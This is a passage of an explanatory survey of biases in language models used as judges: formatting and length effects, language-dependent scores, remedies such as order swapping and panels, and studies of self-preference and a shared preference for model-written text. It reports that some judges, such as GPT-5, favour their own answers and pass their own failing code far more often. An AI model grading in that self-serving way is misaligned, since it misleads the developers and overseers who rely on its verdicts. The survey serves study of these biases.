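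Zhou, Huang and colleagues ran a harsher test. They added an attractive feature to the worse answer in each pair, removed it from the better one, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Changing the formatting reversed 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 14% of those from OpenAI's o4-mini. Changing the length reversed 11% for Claude and 31% for o4-mini. Two of the judges trained specially for grading, Auto-J and Prometheus, did worse overall than any general-purpose model in the test.

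Those percentages leave out the verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Over all twelve biases, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For GPT-3.5 the counts were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points. So for the better judges, a fair part of the changes seems to be noise or a side effect of the filtering.

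Researchers choose most of these features in advance. *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University dated 24 November 2026, instead looks for features that explain disagreements between people and model judges. It then takes cases where the two agreed, adds one such feature to an answer and counts how often the verdict reverses. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the disagreements came from 1,830 cases in five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the most verdicts, 28.6% on average. A focus on implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrite, and 36.6% after a change of length in a separate test.

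This is surprising given Soumik's table, where formatting affected GPT-4o less than any other judge. A "comprehensive list" may suggest thoroughness as well as tidiness, so the two tests may have changed different things. They also measure the effect differently, since opposite changes cancel out in a bias score, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini's position bias, but not in a count of reversals.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and there is less evidence on the newest judges. *Not X, but When* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on Mandarin answers that contained a needless "not X but Y" correction, a common pattern in model prose. The judges compared each answer with a version that made only the positive statement. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Claude showed a moderate preference for keeping the correction (0.630) and GPT a tiny one (0.519).

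### How a length effect can hide from a correlation

Opposite shifts that cancel out can also explain the near-zero correlations. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer on 70% of how-to questions and 30% of yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each. Overall it picks the longer answer half the time, so length and verdict are uncorrelated. Yet padding an answer would still make it more likely to win on how-to questions and less likely to win on yes-or-no questions.

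Differences in quality can also hide a judge's bias toward longer answers. If the longer answer is better in only 40 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge picks it 40 times. A judge that picks it 50 times shows no correlation with length, but ten of those picks are due only to length. Where longer answers are better, a perfect judge's choices correlate positively with length even though the judge is unbiased.

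A judge may also use length only to break near-ties. This seldom matters for natural pairs, which often differ a lot in quality, but an answer and its padded copy are a near-tie by design. Any of these explanations could account for a judge that appears unbiased on a benchmark but changes its verdict after a rewrite. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know which way each verdict changed, broken down by kind of question, and to rerun the judge on the unchanged answers for comparison.

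### The same answer in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used answer pairs from RewardBench that professional translators had put into 22 other languages. Four prompted judges scored each answer from 1 to 5. Four reward models, which developers use in training and which output only a score, rated the same answers on an open scale.

The prompted judges' scores for the same content varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points across languages, with Hindi and Hebrew highest and Italian, French and Spanish among the lowest. The reward models scored English lowest. Languages with less text on the web generally got higher scores, even though models work less well in those languages. For the reward models, the rank correlation between the amount of web text and the score was −0.81. Judges tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but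 uncertainty didn't explain the whole difference.

Pairwise judging within one language doesn't reveal whether the judge favours that language. If a judge adds half a point to everything in Hindi, the better of two Hindi answers still wins. The bias becomes a problem when a developer sets one pass mark for all languages. One reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but it passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Two more recent judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with pass rates differing by 14 to 33 percentage points between the most and least favoured languages.

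A separate pass mark for each language helps only if the system identifies the language correctly. When Hindi content was wrapped in English, a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed texts as English, and the pass rate rose from 50% to 75%.

### Swapping, adjusting and voting

Soumik showed five judge models each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 MT-bench pairs, this raised agreement with people for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points, although only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant. On LLMBar, it lowered agreement for all five, by up to 11 points.

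Most of that loss probably comes from the scoring rule. Suppose order changes a judge's verdict on 20 of 100 pairs. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, it gets about 10 of those 20 right. Under the tie rule it gets none of them right, because LLMBar has no ties, so its accuracy drops by 10 points even though the judge is no worse. A tie still reflects the two conflicting verdicts more accurately than a winner would. A team that needs a winner can average the two verdicts or ask for more evidence.

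Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Combining reasoning, a rubric and judging the answers in both orders gave the best agreement with people on MT-bench, where Claude's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. But that combination did not reduce Claude's preference for markdown, which was 0.73, slightly higher than with the plain prompt.

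For length, the best-known remedy adjusts the scores afterwards. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model and reports the share of wins, which a developer could raise simply by making the model write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. In simplified form:

P(win) = σ(m + bL + d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

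Here m is the model's strength relative to the baseline, L is the difference in length, b is how strongly length sways the judge, and d accounts for the instruction's difficulty. To get the length-controlled win rate, one fits the regression, sets L to 0 and averages P(win) over all instructions. Suppose a model is exactly as strong as the baseline, so that m and d are 0, but writes enough extra text to make bL = 0.85. Its raw win rate would be 70%, and its length-controlled rate would be 50%.

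*RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, which is good evidence that it helps in ranking chatbots. But the regression doesn't separate padding from substance, so a model that writes more because it explains more may be scored too low. It also doesn't correct for formatting. *Auditing the Judge* uses a regression to remove the estimated effects of the features it finds, and this corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that bias had caused.

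Panels of judges help less than their size suggests because the judges share mistakes, and a formula shows how much less. If n judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel:

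n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36. That gives 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 21 / 8.2, or about 2.6 independent votes. Adding judges of the same kind would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, here about 2.8. The formula is exact only under simplifying assumptions such as the equal variances above, as Li and colleagues point out, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

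Even 2.6 votes can be useful, and the *SynthAVE* panel did better than each of its members. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families did not do meaningfully better than its best member. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model on LLMBar, so five votes carried barely more information than one. Mixing model families helps somewhat, since the correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

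A bias that all the judges share is harder to fix, because averaging doesn't reduce it. The five judges in Soumik's table have an average preference for markdown of 0.53, and a majority vote could easily be more one-sided than that. Their length preferences average only 0.18, because two of the five lean slightly the other way. A panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce length bias, but it would do little about formatting bias.

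### When formatting is part of what the judge must measure

We have assumed so far that the edit doesn't matter. That holds for accuracy, since adding a heading and two bullet points to the chatty pasta reply doesn't change the facts in it.

Human-likeness is different because it depends partly on formatting. People chatting with a friend write short, plain messages with the odd typo and almost never use headings. Restyling the pasta reply makes it less like casual human talk, so a good judge of human-likeness should lower its score, and the formula E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)] no longer describes a fair judge. A judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias towards markdown might raise the score instead, which would distort the researcher's measurement of human-likeness.

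The remedies have the same problem. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, which makes sense when comparing chatbots on substance, but here it would remove some of the best evidence about who wrote the text. Controlling for length would discount brevity, which is one of the things that make a message sound like a person's.

The size of the problem for casual talk remains uncertain. Soumik tested only markdown against prose and lists formal versus casual language among the things left unmeasured. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared three model judges with people on more than 27,000 pairs of responses. The judges favoured detail and formality in academic advice more than people did, but in new situations they also favoured empathy, which could help a warm, human-sounding reply.

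*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests judges that label which side a response supports. It changes the response's spelling and punctuation but never adds, removes or reorders a content word. A researcher could do the same to chat messages and have people and model judges rate the original and altered versions for human-likeness. If people took a missing apostrophe as a sign of a human writer and the judge marked it down as a defect, the ratings would show which way the judge's scores were off, and by how much.

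## Do judges favour their own text, or model-written text in general?

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers on MT-bench. This result is hard to interpret because a researcher can swap the order of two answers or remove their headings, but can't change who wrote an answer while keeping everything else the same.

Suppose a judge model wrote the leaflet-like pasta reply and now prefers it to the chatty one, which came from another company's model. There are at least four possible reasons:

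- The leaflet is the better reply.
- The judge recognises its own writing and favours it for that reason.
- The text is familiar. The judge would have been likely to write those words itself, and it gives higher scores to probable text, whoever wrote it.
- The judge likes the way language models write in general, and the leaflet is a more typical example.

Merit is the only fair reason for a judge to prefer a text. A preference for text the judge recognises as its own, or that is familiar to it, helps one model against its competitors, while a general preference for model-written text puts human writers at a disadvantage. These reasons can overlap, because when two models write alike, text from one will be familiar to the other.

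### Can a judge recognise its own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles. Each judge saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and had to pick the better summary in one prompt and its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. For all three models, recognising their own summaries was easiest when the other summary came from a person.

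The paper detects self-preference without human ratings by adding up how often each of two models prefers its own summaries to the other's. If both judges applied the same standard, the two figures would total 100%. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. The total is 130%, so at least one judge must be favouring its own work. The actual totals were above 100% for each pair of judges.

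"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both passed 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose as their recognition improved. The paper suggests that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledges that a correlation can't prove it. Familiarity would also explain the pattern. If a judge assigns higher probability to its own text, it could use that probability both to recognise the text and to judge its quality, so training it to rely on probability for recognition might also change its judgements of quality.

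Labelling the summaries gives more direct evidence. Researchers told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On one of the two article collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2.

Newer evidence suggests that self-recognition matters less. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, ranked answers to doctors' questions with and without the name of each answer's author. Showing the names made the judges slightly less favourable to their own answers. If judges favoured their own answers mainly because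 they knew who wrote them, the names should have strengthened that preference.

### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that familiarity is the underlying cause. They first define self-preference by comparing the judge with human voters:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one)

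The vertical bar means "given that". The formula takes how often the judge agrees with people when they preferred the judge's answer, and subtracts how often it agrees when they preferred the other answer. A judge with no self-preference should score 0.

The test covered eight models and used public votes from Chatbot Arena. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. People preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 42.4%. The difference between these rates gives GPT-4 a bias of 0.52, the highest of the eight. Three of the weaker models had negative scores.

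But this formula can assign a large bias score to a judge that never makes a mistake. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. They vote for GPT-4 in 82 pairs, and the perfect judge agrees with 81 of those votes, or 99%. They vote against GPT-4 in the other 18 pairs, but nine of those votes are mistakes, so the perfect judge agrees with only 50%. The formula gives this judge a bias of 0.49. The error rate in this example is realistic, since two voters who each err 10% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, about as often as people agreed on MT-bench. GPT-4's answers won 88% of the votes in the real data, so much of its measured bias of 0.52 could come from voters' mistakes.

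To test familiarity, the authors used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each word, or piece of a word, given the ones before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Models tend to assign lower perplexity to their own text than to other text.

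Four of the six open models in this test favoured the less surprising (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did, and whether they had written it themselves made no significant difference. This is good evidence that familiarity, rather than recognition of their own writing, explains the bias in those four models. But they were small models from 2023, and the test left out GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexities were unavailable. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted to perplexity more than people did.

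In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report that self-preference across twelve newer judges was related to self-recognition and output length, but less to perplexity. Familiarity therefore seems to be at most part of the explanation.

### Right answers, and wrong answers for the same reason

Questions with checkable answers make it easier to separate merit from favouritism. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families work through maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, then judge their own answers against those of seven others.

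The more accurate models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. On maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, 96.6% of the choices Qwen2.5-72B made in its own favour were correct. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when a weaker one is right. Suppose a model is right in 96 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four, then 96 of those 99 choices, or 97%, are correct.

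Even the 86% may not be favouritism. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem will often repeat it while checking the solution, and will then accept the same wrong result from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline to correct for this. They took questions that the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with a wrong answer from another model, keeping the same opponent:

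Δ = s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

Here, s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the opponent's. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers with probability 0.50 and for other models' wrong answers with probability 0.45, only the difference, 0.05, counts as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, answers that other models had rated as inferior took the place of wrong answers.

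They reran four earlier studies with this baseline, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed, with GPT-4 voting for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 had judged which summaries were inferior, so this reversal depends on those judgements.

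The effect also varied widely between judges. It fell to zero or below for many small models, but Qwen2.5-72B kept 20.0 of its 54.1 points on maths, and Llama 3.3 70B kept 23.3 of its 65.4 on factual questions. The results were similar when every substitute had the same wrong answer as the judge, so the remaining effect is probably not just a judge agreeing with its own conclusion. Larger models tended to keep more of the effect, which matters because researchers usually pick larger models as judges.

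It is unclear whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Using the new baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models. More reasoning effort made no difference on the instruction-following test that Pombal and colleagues used.

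### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove quality differences by pairing equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

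Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, shown in both orders. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs in which both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a large open model, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three had a bias close to zero.

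The baseline corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not for its general preferences for a style or length, although the paper says it removes these. The formula counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so on average the baseline is just half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes. A judge that favours numbered steps and also writes them will therefore get a positive score, even if it would favour the same steps from anyone.

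The scores also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being fair. If those two underrate a model's answers, the method pairs those answers with weaker ones, and the model will appear to favour itself even when it judges fairly. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. To check the automatic labels, three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the labels on 79.8% of pairs. This is reasonable support, since the cases were chosen to be difficult, but errors could still affect some models more than others.

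A bias score near zero doesn't always mean that the judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001 because it almost never made the same choice in both orders.

Despite these problems, Claude's strongly negative score suggests that self-preference is not universal among language models, since a preference for its own style should raise a judge's score. However, the twenty models included none from the GPT family, which showed some of the strongest self-preference in two other studies from 2026.

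### Where the effect persists

Pombal and colleagues tested whether precise criteria stop judges from favouring their own text. Twelve judges received one criterion at a time and decided whether an output met it. For some tasks, an ordinary program could check the answer, such as whether a text contained no commas or whether code passed a particular test. They looked only at criteria that the output had failed and measured how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

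GPT-5 gave the correct verdict on code 97% of the time, but wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as unrelated models' failures. That ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model. On the instruction-following test, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

GPT-5's ratio may arise because it misses the same bugs when checking code that it missed when writing it. To control for difficulty, the study grouped problems by how often all twelve judges went wrong, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. But this control wouldn't detect problems that are especially hard for GPT-5 and not for the other eleven judges. The cause matters more for finding a remedy than for fairness, because GPT-5's score is too high either way.

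Another test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of them subjective. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would predict, and the smallest Gemma 3 model gave itself 10.9 more. The Llama models showed no self-preference. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so any bias the five shared would not show up.

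Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in all eight of their judges. The models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the authors' names. The main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes only the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places. It was about the same without a scoring rubric (+1.26) and smaller for simulated consultations with patients (+0.53 to +0.62).

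| Model | Average rank of its answers | Comparisons it won under its own judging | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The table shows why a judge's win rate for its own answers is a poor measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above nearly everything, but the other judges also put it first most of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked itself near the bottom, though not quite as low as the other judges ranked it.

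The smaller figures in the last column may exaggerate the bias, because the other judges' self-preference affects them too. Suppose eight judges each write one answer and then rank all eight. Seven of them move their own answer to the top and otherwise rank correctly. The eighth is completely fair, and its answer belongs in fourth place. Four of the seven wrote worse answers, and by moving those to the top they push the fair judge's answer down to fifth. Its average rank from the others is then 4.57, while the fair judge ranks it fourth, so the fair judge gets a rank bias of +0.57. That is close to the figure for Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers ranked near the middle. This effect can't exceed one place, so it can't explain the results for the two GPT models. It also adds little to the figure for a model whose answers are already near the bottom, such as Qwen 3.8 27B.

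Comparing judges on the same answer removes differences in answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol may give credit for a real strength in its own answers that the other seven judges miss. Doctors could settle this, but their review was incomplete when the paper appeared.

The studies disagree about how common self-preference is, partly because they tested different models and partly because they used different proxies for quality. Self-preference is probably real and large for some recent judges, especially GPT models, and small or reversed for others, so a researcher can't assume which is true of a new judge.

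### Relatives of the judge

A judge may also favour other models from the same company. In the HealthBench test, the smallest Gemma model gave the two larger Gemma models 8.5 and 5.8 points more than its general leniency would predict. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of +1.27 places when they grouped judges by family, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it can't show how much of the bias comes from family alone.

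Other studies, two of which Żatuchin cites, have left out the judge's own answers. In one, which covered four families of open models, judges raised the results of other models in their family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In the other, on medical questions, the increase was 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Gemma. Judges can also favour models trained on their output, as Pombal and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Developers often train one company's model on text from another's, so a judge from a different company may still be related to the model it judges.

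### A shared taste for model prose

These comparisons are all between models. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models prefer text by other models to text by people. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) write new descriptions of the same items. The same models then chose which product to buy, which paper to include in a literature review, or which film to recommend. Each choice was between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, shown in both orders.

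Model descriptions might simply be better, so people also made the choices, without knowing who had written what. The study counts as bias only the amount by which models chose model-written text more often than people did.

| Items | Author of the model text | People chose the model text | Models chose the model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
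| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between people's preferences and the models' is very large for products, moderate for papers and uneven for films. Most people preferred the human-written product descriptions, while the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's.

The authors acknowledge that the human comparison is weak. It comes from 13 research assistants, with six for each kind of item. Their preferences are treated as an upper limit on how much better the model text really was, but this may be wrong for scientific papers. A person may skim an abstract and miss useful detail that a model, which processes every word, could respond to. The film summaries also differed in content, because the models wrote them from only the title and year. The product result is harder to dismiss, because the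 models had no extra information about the product. They wrote from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, without its prose.

Other findings also suggest that judges favour model-written text in general. All three judges in the study by Panickssery and colleagues preferred their own summaries most strongly when a person had written the alternative. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which judges favoured model-written medical answers over human ones. That preference seemed to depend more on length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who had written the answer. In one experiment, long answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

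The models in the product experiment could have been favouring their own text in particular. Żatuchin tested this by rebuilding the results from 21,828 individual choices. For each kind of item, they form a table with five authors and five judges, in which the diagonal cells hold each judge's choices about its own text. The analysis fits

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose author i's text over the human text, μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how much all the judges favoured author i's text, bⱼ is how much judge j favoured model text in general, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining error. The own-model premium, γ, applies only when author and judge are the same model. In a complete table, γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the others. For products this was 78.8% − 77.5%, or 1.3 percentage points.

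Across the three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether this was chance, Żatuchin reassigned the judges' names in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen gave a premium at least as large, so the result is not significant. The test would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one below 3. By contrast, every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time.

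Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question affects its business. But the calculation uses public data, and the rebuilt tables match all 75 published values.

This result is compatible with the medical rankings. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Each choice was between a model's text and a person's, so no judge chose between its own text and another model's. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two models' outputs than when they scored outputs one at a time. A judge may prefer almost any model's text to a person's and still prefer its own to another model's.

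### Why a judge from another company is only half a remedy

A judge that favours its own text, or text from its own model family, is unfair to competing models. A judge that favours model-written text in general is unfair to people, and it also distorts any study that uses human text as the standard.

A simple formula shows the difference:

score = q + m (if a model wrote the text) + s (if the judge wrote it)

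Here q is the true quality, m is the bonus for model-written text and s is the extra bonus for the judge's own text. Suppose Claude, GPT and a friend in Denver answer the pasta question equally well, so q is 6 for each, and that m is 1 and s is 0.5. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity all the judges have the same biases.

| Judge | Friend's reply | Claude's reply | GPT's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
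| Claude | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemini | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Average of Claude, GPT and Gemini | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

When Claude is the judge, its own reply unfairly beats GPT's. Switching to Gemini removes that advantage because Gemini wrote neither reply, but the human friend's reply is still a full point behind. A panel of models from all three companies also treats Claude and GPT equally, but it doesn't reduce the friend's deficit because every judge adds the same bonus to model-written text.

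In the product experiment, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen, which come from three companies that had no part in making GPT-4, all strongly preferred GPT-4's descriptions to the human ones. Using any of them as the judge instead of GPT-4 would have removed GPT-4's possible bias towards its own text, but the result would have been much the same.

Researchers can often ignore m when they only compare two chatbots on accuracy, because both chatbots receive it and it cancels out. It doesn't cancel when they test whether a chatbot's conversation is as good or as natural as a person's, because only the chatbot receives it. In the example, Gemini would rate both chatbots above the friend, even though all three replies were equally good.

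The bonus may also depend on which model wrote the text. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53 percentage points more often than people did, but chose GPT-3.5's only 37 points more often. An outside judge that compared each model's text with human text would therefore have overstated GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 by 16 points.

This is a particular problem for studies of humanizing. If the bonus rewards typical model prose, a chatbot will lose some of it by writing more like a person. Suppose q now stands for human-likeness, and training raises a chatbot's q from 6 to 6.5 but cuts its bonus from 1 to 0.2. Its score falls from 7.0 to 6.7 even though it has become more human-like. A judge from another company would make the same mistake.

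The less biased remedies for self-preference don't address a general preference for model-written text either. Yang and colleagues had judges pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the result. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the more biased models. But if a judge's preference for model prose affects its verdicts on depth and clarity, the human text will lose on those criteria too. To measure how much judges favour model text, researchers need people to rate human and model text under the same conditions as the judge, as Laurito and colleagues did, but with many more than six raters for each kind of item.

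## What "human-like" can mean

People and model judges can only rate human-likeness consistently if they know what to look for. Researchers use the word for at least five different qualities:

- Passing for a person means that people who read the output, or talk with its writer, believe that the writer is human. The measure is the share of them who say so.
- Human tone means that the wording sounds more like something a particular person would say than like a manual or a database.
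- Human claims are statements or hints that the writer has something that people have and chatbots lack, such as a body, a family or a childhood.
- Matching the human spread means that a large set of outputs resembles a large set written by people in the same situation, including how much the outputs differ from each other.
- Staying in character means that the output fits one specified character, who needn't be typical or even human.

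Papers can use "human-like" for different items on this list. *HAL* (2026), a training method, looks for the traits that separate people from machines in dialogues such as Turing tests, where a person has to tell the two apart, so its "human-likeness" means passing. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) defines human-likeness as fitting the human spread, meaning the distribution of linguistic features in a given kind of text. A model could improve on one of these measures while getting worse on the other.

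### Three replies to one message

Suppose someone writes, "I was so tired yesterday that I fell asleep on the bus." Here are three possible replies:

- Warm: "That sounds exhausting! Falling asleep on the bus is a sure sign you needed the rest. Is tonight looking any quieter?"
- Curt: "did you miss yuor stop"
- Tired: "I was tired yesterday too."

The table gives a plausible ranking for each quality. The character in the last row is Pip, a cheerful robot receptionist that knows it is a robot.

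| | Warm | Curt | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing for a person | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Human tone | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Human claims | none | none | 1st |
| Matching the human spread | can't tell | can't tell | can't tell |
| Staying in character as Pip | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

These rankings are guesses, and some are debatable. The curt reply probably passes as human most easily because people associate typos with hurried typing and polished sympathy with chatbots, though a chatbot can produce a typo when a prompt asks for one. The warm reply has the friendliest tone. The tired reply is the only one whose speaker claims to have a body and a past. It also fits Pip worst, since robots don't get tired. If the character were a night nurse who hates small talk, the curt reply would probably fit best.

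Only a set of replies can match or fail to match the human spread. Suppose a hundred friends answered the bus message and thirty of them asked about the stop. A chatbot that always sent the curt reply would be sending something a real friend might write, but its hundred replies would look nothing like the friends' hundred. Conversely, if a program took real replies to a thousand different messages and handed them out at random, their vocabulary and grammar would match the human spread, but its answer to the bus message might have nothing to do with the bus.

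### How HumT measures tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measure human tone by asking how well a text would work as a quotation from a person. Their score, HumT, uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to compare the text's probability with "He said" or "She said" in front of it and its probability with "It said" in front of it:

T(s) = log [ (P(He said s) + P(She said s)) / P(It said s) ]

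The score is calculated by putting "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of a text, cut to its first 300 characters, and taking the probability GPT-2 gives to each whole string. The "he" and "she" probabilities are added together and divided by the "it" probability, and the score is the log of that ratio. Suppose "He said Hello!" and "She said Hello!" each have a probability of three in a million, and "It said Hello!" has two in a million. The ratio is 6/2 = 3, so the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Sentences such as "I'd like to eat healthy" score above zero, while computer code tends to score below it.

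As written, the formula also includes how common the three openings are on their own. This shifts the score's zero point but matters much less when comparing two texts. As a check on the score, four students judged whether texts seemed to come from a human-like entity. They agreed well with each other (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was above 0.6), and the texts they called human-like had higher scores on average. The students already knew the project, so their idea of a human tone may have been close to the researchers' own.

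HumT scores rise with warm words and personal pronouns, especially "I", and fall with long words and analytical language. Ayad and Mitra (2026) point out in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* that this equates a human style with a friendly and intimate one, and may overlook people who are rude or cold. A curt reply could therefore score low even if every reader thought a person had written it.

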